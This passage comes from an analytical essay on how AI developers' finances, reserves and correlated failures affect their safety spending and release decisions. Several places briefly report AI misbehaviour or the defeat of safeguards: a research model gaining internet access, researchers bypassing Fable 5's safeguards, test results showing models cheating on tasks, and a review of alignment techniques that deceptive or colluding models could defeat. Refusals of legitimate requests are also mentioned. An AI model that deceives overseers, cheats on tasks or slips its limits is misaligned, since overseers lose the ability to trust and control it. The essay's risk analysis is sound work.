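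Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

By a rough calculation, Anthropic would run out of money around August 2029 if its sales stopped growing. This assumes that sales stay at $17 billion a quarter, that its commitments cover all the computing it needs, and that its other cash costs stay at about $4.6 billion a quarter. It would use about $20 billion of the $146.6 billion in the first year. After that, its payments for computing would average about $116 billion a year, well above its annual revenue of $68 billion. If it also spent another 5% of revenue on safety, the money would run out about seven weeks sooner. If sales fell by 25% at the start and never recovered,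 it would run out in early 2029.

Anthropic would have ways to avoid this. The calculation leaves out the November share sale, and the company could cut other research or rent out spare capacity. About $213.8 billion of the commitments come from deals that someone has a right to end, or that start only if certain conditions are met. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors describes a cancellable contract with SpaceX that costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Spare capacity may not be worth much, though, because the most likely reason for having it is a fall in demand for AI, and other developers would then be trying to rent out theirs too.

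Once Anthropic has a fixed contract for chips, it can use some of them for safety research without spending extra cash. But holding back a finished model becomes more expensive, because Anthropic must keep paying for the chips without earning revenue from the model. A developer with large commitments can therefore afford a lot of safety research but not many long delays.

OpenAI has published no comparable schedule of payments. It rents computing power on a similar scale, so its cash probably overstates its room too.

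### A developer inside a larger company

Google has controlled Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, since buying it in 2014. Google DeepMind cannot go bankrupt separately from Google, and its financial limit is how much Google is willing to spend on it.

Google could spend a great deal on safety. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $127.6 billion, seven and a half times Anthropic's, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). The $0.85 billion a quarter that would cut Anthropic's adjusted profit by a third is 0.7% of Google's revenue. Google also earns most of its money from products that existed before its AI models, so it could delay a model for several months and still pay its bills.

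A rich owner can still stop funding a subsidiary, as General Motors did with Cruise. Google has stronger reasons to keep funding DeepMind, because it uses DeepMind's models in its search engine and many other products. But Google would still earn money from AI if DeepMind fell behind, since Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, according to Rijo.

If a shortage of money were what kept safety budgets low, DeepMind should be noticeably more careful than OpenAI, which has weaker finances. Test results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026 give little sign of this. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated on tasks in 8.0% of runs, against 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. However, cheating is only one kind of fault, and a model's behaviour is a poor measure of what its developer spent on safety.

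### What developers disclose about safety spending

Nobody outside these companies knows what they spend on safety. Reports on Anthropic's accounts give figures for computing, donations and pay in shares, but none for safety. Kahn separates computing for research from computing for serving customers, and both include some safety work. Researchers use the first to test models for dangerous abilities, and the systems that watch for misuse run on the second.

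In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new team on controlling superhuman AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, a promise that outsiders could in principle have checked. Fortune reported that the team, which OpenAI closed less than a year later, had never received anything close to that share.

Common claims that developers spend 1%, or a few percent, of their budgets on safety are worth repeating only with a source for the spending and a definition of safety. Some are based on counts of researchers or papers, which leave out computing, the largest cost. The definition matters because much of the work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company could report a large or a tiny safety budget depending on whether it counted that cost as safety.

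How much difference the 5% in the example would make depends on the missing number, the share of Anthropic's research computing that went to safety. If that share was a tenth in the first half of 2026, it came to about $1 billion, and another 5% of revenue would nearly have doubled it. If the share was only a hundredth, the same money would have multiplied the safety budget by more than nine. Safety work might absorb twice its current budget without much waste, but probably not nine times, because it would run short of experienced researchers.

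Anthropic has warned that stricter enforcement of its usage policies and commercial terms could slow its growth. It disclosed that customers it had identified as breaking those rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

This is the most Anthropic could lose by dropping the customers it has caught, and the real cost would be lower. Some would stay and follow the rules. Others broke commercial terms in ways that may have endangered nobody. While chips are scarce, every customer who leaves also frees some computing capacity, so Anthropic could rent less at short notice. At the high end, dropping all of them would still cost more each quarter than the extra 5% for safety.

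### What happened when developers were cautious

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave something up for the sake of safety or principle, and the commercial results are partly visible.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Customers could still use the models already released. OpenAI's total costs in the third quarter were about $23.5 billion, so even if everything it spent during those eleven days had been wasted, the direct cost would have been about $2.8 billion. The true figure must be much lower, because most of the company was still working.

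The search for $30 billion from investors began that same month and went badly. The pause may not have been the reason, because OpenAI had also just told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Landymore reports that investors complained about the spending and the unclear accounts, and does not mention the pause.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview lasted longer. In April, the company offered the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Those organisations used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

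Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, even though the restriction was in force for most of it. The restriction may have reduced that growth, or it may have cost Anthropic very little, because the company was short of chips and might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone.

Customers complained that the safeguards on the general release made the model refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic later updated its models so that the safeguards stepped in 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often per session on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. It also introduced a way to monitor business customers without storing their data. The percentages alone don't show whether the new safeguards catch dangerous requests as well as the old ones did. If they do,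 much of the earlier trouble with customers came from poor safeguards, and better engineering removed it. If they catch fewer, Anthropic gave up some safety for sales.

Anthropic's revenue growth fell to 47% in the third quarter, but its models were behind its rivals' for part of that time, and Mowshowitz adds that customers may use less AI in the summer. One of those rival models, OpenAI's Astra, competed well even though OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. This is some evidence against the view that caution loses customers.

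In the third case, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a danger to national security. In the lawsuit that followed, described in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case again.

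Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. The refusal did not threaten the company's survival, at least in the first eight months. Its cost is harder to judge, because Anthropic's lost government sales are not public and some customers or staff may have come to the company because it refused. The case is also better evidence about the cost of angering a government than about the cost of testing a model for longer.

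None of these episodes shows how much caution cost, because nobody knows what the same company would have earned without it. Sales were growing so fast that even a serious loss would be hard to see. If caution had cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter revenue, its growth would have been 47% instead of about 54%, and an outsider could have blamed the difference on a rival's new model or a slow August. The companies also chose when to be cautious. OpenAI could pause because it already had good models on sale, and Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because most of its money came from businesses. A developer about to run out of money might have found either choice much more expensive, or might never have made it.

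### What developers would have to disclose

The most useful disclosure would be an annual figure for safety spending, with staff and computing listed separately and a clear rule for counting work that also improves the product. Auditors could check this figure as they check other costs. Developers could also publish, for each major model, when it was ready to sell, when they released it and the reason for any gap. Outsiders can see when a model comes out, but they can't tell whether it was held back for safety testing or by a wait for chips.

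OpenAI would need to publish its cash, available credit and payment due dates to show its financial limit. Anthropic has already published most of this, but it would help to know how much of each year's computing bill it could cancel, postpone or pass on to someone else. Both companies could then publish the results of the 90-day delay test that Sharma proposes.

To measure how many customers a safeguard drives away, a developer would need to compare customers who had it with similar ones who did not. Anthropic may already have the data. When it relaxed its safeguards, medical and biological users saw a very large change, while people who used the models to write advertisements or check invoices presumably saw almost none. If the first group's spending then grew faster than the second's, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much revenue Anthropic had been losing because of the stricter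 safeguards.

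## Whether losses and deployments can be undone

A large reserve lets a developer pay for a mistake, but not always undo it. After a bad release, a developer may want to withdraw the model, repair the harm and restore its business, and it can achieve one of these without the others. Knight Capital stopped its faulty software within 45 minutes but still bore the loss, and it had to give up most of the company to raise the money to continue. Cruise took its cars off the road and paid the injured pedestrian, but it still closed.

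### Switching off a model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody. Fable 5 was unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

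The government had learned that Amazon's researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same weaknesses, but the company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the restored product is slightly less useful to customers.

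A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, has no such switch, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the developer cannot recall the weights and that users can get past the built-in safeguards by training the model further. A new filter like Anthropic's would stop only the people who chose to install it.

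A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that governments could still do a lot to limit the use of a published model. People have to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from a large cloud company, and an American ban would reach both. A ban would probably keep ordinary businesses from using the model. It would do less to stop a criminal who already had a copy, and the writer admits that US law cannot easily reach servers abroad. A ban could therefore end much of the model's use, but perhaps not the most dangerous uses.

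A hosted model also becomes impossible to recall if somebody steals its weights, so money spent on preventing theft protects the developer's ability to switch the model off.

### What remains after a withdrawal

Switching off a model prevents further harm but does not undo harm already done. If an AI agent has deleted a customer's records, a backup may bring them back. If it has paid an invoice twice, the developer can refund the money. But if someone has used a model to steal medical records and put them online, nobody can make them secret again. The ruin model measures all these losses in money, which makes sense for the company's accounts but not for the people harmed.

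Anthropic's business seems to have recovered well from the suspension. Its other models had stayed available, and its revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the market had returned to where it was before the order, but investors still faced the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models again. After the government lifted the ban, FutureSearch updated its earlier forecast of the effects on the company. It estimated that half to three quarters of the damage to Anthropic's worst-case prospects had disappeared, and moved its middle forecast for Anthropic's stock market debut from December to November.

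Some customers may still have left for good. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that foreign customers might drift toward suppliers in their own countries, and such losses would be hard to see in Anthropic's total revenue while it was growing so fast. The suspension was also a mild test, because it lasted less than three weeks and no serious harm became known.

### Delays, customers and contracts

A developer that postpones a release can still release the model later, but it loses the sales it would have made in the meantime. If customers move to a rival during the delay, the developer may lose their later business too. A better model might recover them, since many could switch back as easily as they left, but this is less likely if they have rebuilt their software around the rival's model.

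Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts for computing power are hard to undo, but its contract with SpaceX lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investor site InterCapital. Leaving would cost Anthropic three more monthly payments, or about $3.75 billion. SpaceX can leave too, so Anthropic could lose that capacity with three months' warning.

### How small risks add up

Some losses leave no company to restore. Liquidation is an absorbing state, and so is forced closure if nobody reverses the order. If the chance of entering such a state is h in each period, the chance of having entered it after n periods is

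1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

The AI Futures Project gave a hazard of 1% a month as a possible ceiling. At that rate, the chance of the event is 11.4% within a year and 30.4% within three years. A 2% yearly chance of forced closure means an 18.3% chance over ten years.

A larger reserve would not reduce that 18.3% chance of closure, because a government can close a company however much money it has. In the earlier ruin example, the safest budget reduced the chance of ever running out of money to 2.7%. If the same company also had a 2% yearly chance of forced closure, closure within ten years would be nearly seven times as likely as ever running out of money. To keep the ten-year chance of closure below 5%, the company would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 0.5%.

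These totals assume that the hazard stays constant. If a hazard of 1% a month halved every year, the total chance of the event would never exceed about 21%. A developer might therefore accept one dangerous year to make later years much safer, but not the same danger every year.

When one possible outcome is absorbing, meaning it cannot be undone, the average result can look excellent even though the most likely result is a total loss. Suppose a company has a 90% chance each year of doubling in value and a 10% chance of closing with nothing. Its value grows by 80% a year on average, and after ten years the average is 357 times its starting value. But the company has only a 35% chance of surviving that long. If it does, it is worth 1,024 times its starting value, and this outcome accounts for the whole average.

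An investor with shares in hundreds of such companies would get close to the average return if the companies failed independently, and might want all of them to keep taking the risk. The staff of one company cannot spread their risk this way, and neither can humanity if the absorbing event is a catastrophe that affects everyone.

### How much to stake on a repeated bet

In 1956, John Kelly gave gamblers a rule for a milder version of this problem. His gambler bets repeatedly on a biased coin, knows the odds, and stakes the same fraction of current wealth each time. The rule is to choose the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, and *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) explains how to find it.

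If the gambler wins or loses exactly the amount staked, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, where f is the fraction staked. Over many bets, the share won approaches the probability of winning, p. Wealth therefore grows per bet by a factor of about

(1 + f)^p · (1 − f)^(1 − p),

which is largest when f = 2p − 1. A gambler with a 75% chance of winning should stake half of current wealth each time.

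| Share of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 14.0% |
| 80% | 40% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 45% | −9.0% |
| 100% | 50% | Nothing left after the first loss |

The average gain rises with the stake, so a gambler who looked only at averages would stake everything on every bet and have a 5.6% chance of surviving ten bets. The Kelly rule avoids this by taking into account that gains and losses multiply. A gambler who loses 90% must multiply the remaining money by ten to recover, and one who loses everything cannot recover.

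Many people stake less than the rule allows. In this example, staking 25% instead of 50% cuts growth by a little over a quarter but cuts its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuates, by 78%. A smaller stake also protects against overestimating the chance of winning. If the true chance is 60%, the right stake is 20%. A gambler who believes the chance is 75% and stakes 50% will lose about 3.3% of their money per bet in the long run, even though the bet is favourable.

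Kelly's gambler can keep betting with any amount above zero, but a company may have to stop much sooner, as Knight nearly did. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) adds a threshold of this kind. If the gambler's wealth falls to the threshold, the betting ends and the gambler gets a smaller amount, much as a liquidator might sell a company's assets cheaply. The gambler chooses one stake at the start and keeps it throughout.

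Zhang and colleagues prove that if wealth moves without jumps, the best stake is always below Kelly's, as long as wealth could reach the threshold in the time available. In their main example, the Kelly stake is 10%. Over a very long period, a gambler who starts with 2.7 times the threshold should stake only 6.8%, and one who starts with 7.4 times the threshold should stake 8.3%. The best stake is even lower over some shorter periods, because the gambler has less time to earn back the cost of a liquidation. By this reasoning, a developer with a small reserve should take less risk than a richer one, even if its managers are no more cautious by nature.

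The best stake can exceed the Kelly stake only if a single loss can take the gambler's wealth below the threshold by more than the cost of liquidation. Suppose the gambler has 105, the threshold is 100 and liquidation pays 90. A gambler who stakes 22% and loses has about 82 left, but liquidation still pays 90, so the gambler avoids part of the loss. This makes a large stake more attractive. Zhang and colleagues find this effect only when wealth is close to the threshold and liquidation costs little. An AI developer might be in a similar position if it were close to failure, faced a sudden loss such as a court judgment, and still expected a buyer to pay its owners well. The paper's model has no creditors, but in practice somebody would have to bear the rest of the loss.

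A developer cannot use the Kelly rule to decide how much to risk on its next release. The rule's advantage appears over many bets, and a developer releases only a few major models a year. A gambler who follows the rule and stakes 50% in the example above still has a 26% chance of being down about 44% or more after four bets. The developer also doesn't know its odds and cannot freely choose the size of its stake. It can offer a hosted model to a few customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but if it publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. Cutting the number of users by 90% may not cut the possible harm by 90%, because a single attacker could do most of it. The rule still gives a good reason to avoid a release that could end the company, even if the average result looks favourable.

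### When to stop waiting

Waiting gives a developer time to make a model safer, but the company may fail in the meantime. A simple model of timing compares the two. Let r be the background risk, the hazard of failing while waiting, and P(t) the chance that a release at time t goes well. The chance of getting through both the wait and the release is

exp(−rt) · P(t).

Waiting longer improves this chance as long as P′/P is greater than r, where P′ is the rate at which P is rising. The developer should therefore wait while the chance of a safe release grows by a larger proportion each month than the background risk takes away, and release the model when the two are equal. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes this rule for AI far more capable than people, where the danger is human extinction, but it also applies to a company's survival.

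For example, a release today might have a 20% chance of ruining the developer, and safety work might halve that chance every three months. The best time to release then depends on how likely the developer is to fail while it waits.

| Chance of failing per month of waiting | Best wait | Chance that the release ruins the company | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 14 months | 0.9% | 96.5% |
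| 2% | 4 months | 8.0% | 85.0% |
| 5% | 2 weeks | 17.8% | 80.2% |

The company with a 5% monthly chance of failure gains almost nothing by waiting, since an immediate release would give it an 80% chance of survival. It serves its own interests best by releasing a model that is nearly as dangerous as it was at the start. If a bad release would also harm the public, other people would want the company to wait much longer, because its bankruptcy would harm them far less than it would harm the company.

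Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early release, because a short wait is enough if the danger falls quickly and waiting achieves little if it hardly falls. Bostrom also expects safety researchers to make their fastest progress just after an advanced system first exists, when they can test the system itself. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for a few months to a few years. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, releasing it soon after good results and continuing to work on it after bad ones is better than fixing a date in advance.

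In the simple model, release is a single event that ends the danger. A developer that releases a new AI model every few months never reaches that point and has to make the release decision again each time.

### When a delay cannot be undone

A delay can't be undone for anyone who dies before it ends. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligent AI might cure most of the diseases that kill them. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase the life expectancy of people alive today unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the AI safer, waiting is often the better choice in Bostrom's models. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

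Bostrom lists several ways a pause could do lasting damage. A short pause might turn into a ban that nobody lifts. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while training stopped, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse another one when they needed it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* discusses the commercial version of this argument. Economists usually advise a company to delay an irreversible investment when the outcome is very uncertain, because it may learn in the meantime that the investment would be a mistake. But waiting is worth much less if a rival could take the market first. The paper assumes that coming second in the race for the most advanced AI would be worth almost nothing. That has not been true of ordinary models so far, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the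 summer of 2026 while its models were behind. It might be true of a system that could quickly improve itself.

A delay also takes longer than a release to become irreversible. A developer cannot take back dangerous weights even an hour after publishing them, but it can usually still sell a model after delaying it for a month. If it delays for two years, it might lose its market. The risk of permanent damage is therefore a good argument against a long or open-ended delay, but a weak one against a few more weeks of testing.

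### Evidence from rollbacks, staged releases and refinancing

Anthropic could use the Fable 5 suspension to measure how many customers a withdrawal permanently drives away. It could compare how much customers who had started using Fable 5 were spending six months later with how much similar customers who had stayed on older models were spending. It would need to count foreign customers separately, because the order was aimed at them and they had the most reason to look for another supplier. If foreign customers left and did not return after July, the market loss was harder to reverse than the withdrawal.

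Records of staged releases would show whether releasing to a few customers first limits the harm. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, two governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, yet Amazon's researchers got round them within three days of the launch. Anthropic considers that bypass minor. Developers could record when each serious fault first appeared, how many people had access by then and how long the repair took. If most serious faults appeared only after the full release, starting with a few customers would offer little protection.

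The terms on which a company can raise money after a loss show how well it can recover. If an AI developer could raise money after a large loss on nearly the same terms as before, investors' money would protect it almost as well as a larger cash reserve. If it had to give investors most of its shares, as Knight did, it might avoid insolvency but its existing shareholders could lose control. No leading AI developer appears to have needed money straight after a loss larger than its cash, so the best evidence for now comes from other industries.

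## Whether failures are independent or come together

The ruin model treats losses as independent. In practice, one fault could defeat several safeguards, harm thousands of customers on the same day, and frighten investors just when the developer needs them. The same fault could also appear in several developers' models. How often failures happen together affects how large a reserve a developer needs and how much its safety spending achieves.

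Two events are statistically independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several safeguards, customers or companies fail at once, so multiplying their separate chances of failure gives far too low a chance that they all fail.

### Safeguards in one system

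Suppose a developer protects a model with five safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs, filters outputs, runs software that looks for suspicious accounts, and has staff review a sample of conversations. Each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, all five safeguards miss one dangerous request in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's misses have one shared cause, such as requests written in a code that neither the software nor the staff can read. That cause alone lets through 0.5% of dangerous requests (5% of 10%), 500 times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. If the safeguards always miss the same requests, 10% get through and four of the five safeguards add no protection.

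| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of misses share a cause | All fail, if fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% | 10% |

If there is a small chance that a shared cause makes all the safeguards fail together, the third safeguard still more than halves the danger, but the fourth and fifth barely reduce it further. The developer would do better to look for the shared cause than to pay for a sixth safeguard.

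The same problem limits how much safety spending can protect the company. In the earlier ruin example, each billion dollars of safety spending prevents about a third of the remaining losses. If 5% of the original losses come from causes that no safeguard can stop, the lowest ruin probability the company can reach rises from 2.7% to 5.8%, and the safest amount to spend falls from $7.5 billion a year to about $6 billion.

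A developer that doesn't know how its safeguards' failures overlap can still work out the best and worst cases. If two controls fail with probabilities p and q, the chance that both fail lies between the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ chance that both fail ≤ min(p, q).

If one control fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both fail together between 0 and 10% of the time. The figure is 0 if their failures never overlap, 2% if they are independent, and 10% if the better control fails only when the worse one does.

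*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system. It treats two controls as possibly correlated unless the organisation has tested the system with both degraded. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure leads to better decisions, but its bounds on the overall failure rate are standard mathematics. They are so cautious that a developer with five safeguards that each fail 10% of the time could not claim an overall failure rate below 10% until it had some evidence about how the failures overlap.

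### Which training methods fail together

The layers that matter most for catastrophic risk may overlap more than the filters in this example. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and ask which of seven conditions could make each one fail. They reasoned from the literature and ran no experiments, and they call their results exploratory and uncertain.

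Three of the cheaper techniques share almost all their weaknesses, so a developer that used all three could see them fail together. In the first, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn higher ratings. In the second, an AI system does the rating, guided by written rules. In the third, a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. Dung and Mai think all three could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developer's goals, or if checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it. The first could also fail once a model is so capable that people can no longer judge its answers, and the other two could fail if AI abilities jump suddenly from one generation of models to the next.

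Other techniques have different weaknesses but tend to cost more. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but would fail if they colluded. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, avoids the collusion problem, but a model that became deceptive early might fool it. Dung and Mai suggest that the two together would cover most of the seven conditions, if developers can make debate work in a leading model. Both could still fail if the model behaved well in training but differently in unfamiliar situations. Dung and Mai find this weakness in every technique except "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it.

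These ratings are rough. In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. The paper's table shows no weakness to deception or collusion for this technique, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The paper leaves out monitoring and testing, which might catch problems that training missed. It lists conditions that could defeat a technique, but not how likely they are. If deceptive models turn out to be very rare, it matters little that several techniques fail against them.

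If the analysis is roughly right, though, a developer on a tight budget will tend to buy safeguards that fail together, because they are cheaper. The developer may therefore get less protection than its spending and number of safeguards suggest.

### Customers of one model

Insurance works because most customers' losses are independent. Suppose a million companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000. An insurer that covers them all can expect to pay $500 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be within about $10 million of that figure, so an insurer that charges each company $600 a year is practically certain to have enough.

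But if every company uses the same AI model and the losses all come from one fault in it, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other. The average is still $500 million a year, but a year's premiums of $600 million would cover only about 1% of the $50 billion. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures, which are not estimated from data, to illustrate how much a shared fault could add to the expected cost of covering AI agents.

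They also prove that signing up more customers does not make the average loss per customer more predictable when the losses come from a shared fault, as it would if the losses were independent. In a very large pool, the insurer's chance of ruin is at least the chance of the fault, unless the insurer holds enough money per customer to cover the losses. If the fault has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer without that much money has at least about a 9.6% chance of ruin over ten years.

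Insurers seem to treat failures that come together differently from independent ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on what insurers say publicly. Many of the products cover ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing facts, but none covers losses that one model causes across many insured companies. The paper cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

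Leung and colleagues argue that a model fault is harder to insure against than a hurricane, though both can hit many customers at once. Insurers do cover hurricanes. Each has a name, a date and a measurable wind speed, so a contract can pay out when a storm reaches a certain strength. When a model begins to make subtle mistakes, the start and scale of the problem are not obvious. The number of companies exposed also keeps growing, and a premium large enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay.

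The paper lists six ways to spread the risk, from contracts in which the developer covers some of its customers' losses to a government guarantee. Some developers already offer narrow versions of these contracts, mostly for copyright claims. Broader ones would move the shared loss from customers to the developer. With ten million customers, the fault in the example would cost $500 billion, more than three times the cash and credit that Anthropic had at the end of September. Companies could form a mutual insurer, as Trout proposes for developers, but its members would all claim at once after a shared fault. Investors could take on the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a specified event, but nobody has agreed on what that event should be for AI.

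As Xu and colleagues note, developers' contracts often refuse responsibility for customers' wider losses, so most of the $50 billion would probably fall on the customers. The developer could still lose a great deal, because customers who suffered the same loss on the same day might all cancel in the same month, and courts might not uphold every contract.

One advantage of a shared model is that a developer hosting it can repair such a fault for everyone at once, which limits how long the harm lasts. If a million companies each used a different program, each would have to find its own fault.

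### The ruin example with larger, rarer losses

The ruin model can show the effect of losses arriving together instead of separately. The developer in the earlier example has a $30 billion reserve and $6 billion of annual income after spending $4 billion a year on safety. Its losses average $15 billion each and occur about once every ten years, and its ruin probability is 5.7%.

Suppose losses come in groups of four, so that the average combined loss is $60 billion and one arrives about every 40 years. Losses still average $1.5 billion a year, but the probability of ruin rises to 17%. Each combined loss has a 61% chance of exceeding the starting reserve on its own, compared with 14% for each separate loss before.

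| Average loss | Years between losses at $4 billion of safety spending | Ruin probability at $4 billion | Lowest ruin probability | Safety spending that meets a 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 10 | 5.7% | 2.7% | $2.6 billion to $9.5 billion |
| $30 billion | 20 | 11.9% | 6.4% | $4.6 billion to $9.1 billion |
| $60 billion | 40 | 17.4% | 9.8% | $6.9 billion to $8.0 billion |
| $150 billion | 99 | 21.7% | 12.6% | None |

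Bundling the losses has the same effect on the ruin probability as shrinking the reserve. With losses four times as large, a $30 billion reserve protects the developer only as well as $7.5 billion did before, and the developer would need $120 billion to bring the ruin probability back to 5.7%. The range of acceptable safety spending also narrows at both ends. The lower limit rises from $2.6 billion to $6.9 billion a year, much more than the upper limit falls, so a developer that wrongly assumed its losses were independent would be more likely to spend too little than too much.

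A developer whose losses come together would also get less warning. The chance of going ten years without a loss is 36% if losses come separately and 78% if they come in bundles of four. A decade without losses is therefore weak evidence of safety if the losses would come together, and no leading AI developer has sold its models on a large scale for that long.

### An accident and a loss of funding

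A developer is most likely to need new money just after an accident, when investors may be least willing to provide it. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and investors refuse to fund AI companies in one year out of ten. If the two are independent, both happen in 1% of years. If investors refuse in half of the years with an accident, both happen in 5%.

The ruin example can include this too. Half of the $30 billion reserve might be a credit line that lenders withdraw after the first large loss. Customers might also leave, permanently cutting income after safety spending from $6 billion to $4 billion a year. With safety spending still at $4 billion, the ruin probabilities are as follows.

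| What happens after the first loss | Average loss of $15 billion | Average loss of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and income stay the same | 5.7% | 17.4% |
| Lenders withdraw the credit | 11.9% | 20.9% |
| Customers leave | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Both | 15.5% | 24.7% |

With ordinary losses, lost customers and withdrawn credit together nearly triple the probability of ruin. Withdrawn credit matters more, because $30 billion would have covered most first losses and $15 billion covers far fewer. With the larger losses, even the full reserve was too small to protect the company well, so losing half of it makes less difference.

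Money for AI companies can become scarce without any accident. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, to 11.9% below its October peak, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Investors worried about high borrowing costs, overpriced shares, and governments pausing data-centre construction after the Democrats' midterm election victories. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached a record high. CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, and Nvidia's fell 9%.

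This episode shows that chip makers, data-centre companies and their lenders can all get into difficulty on the same day. A developer that counts on credit from its suppliers, or on selling shares in them, might see several parts of its reserve shrink together. The episode does not show that an accident would cut off a developer's funding, because no accident caused it. It also did not stop Anthropic from raising at least $81 billion two weeks later.

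A developer can reduce this risk by raising money before it needs it. It would still have that cash after an accident, whereas lenders might withdraw a promise of credit. But the developer has to sell shares or pay interest to raise money it may never use.

### Several developers at once

Switching to another developer's model works well for customers when their usual model has an outage, but less well when both models make the same mistake.

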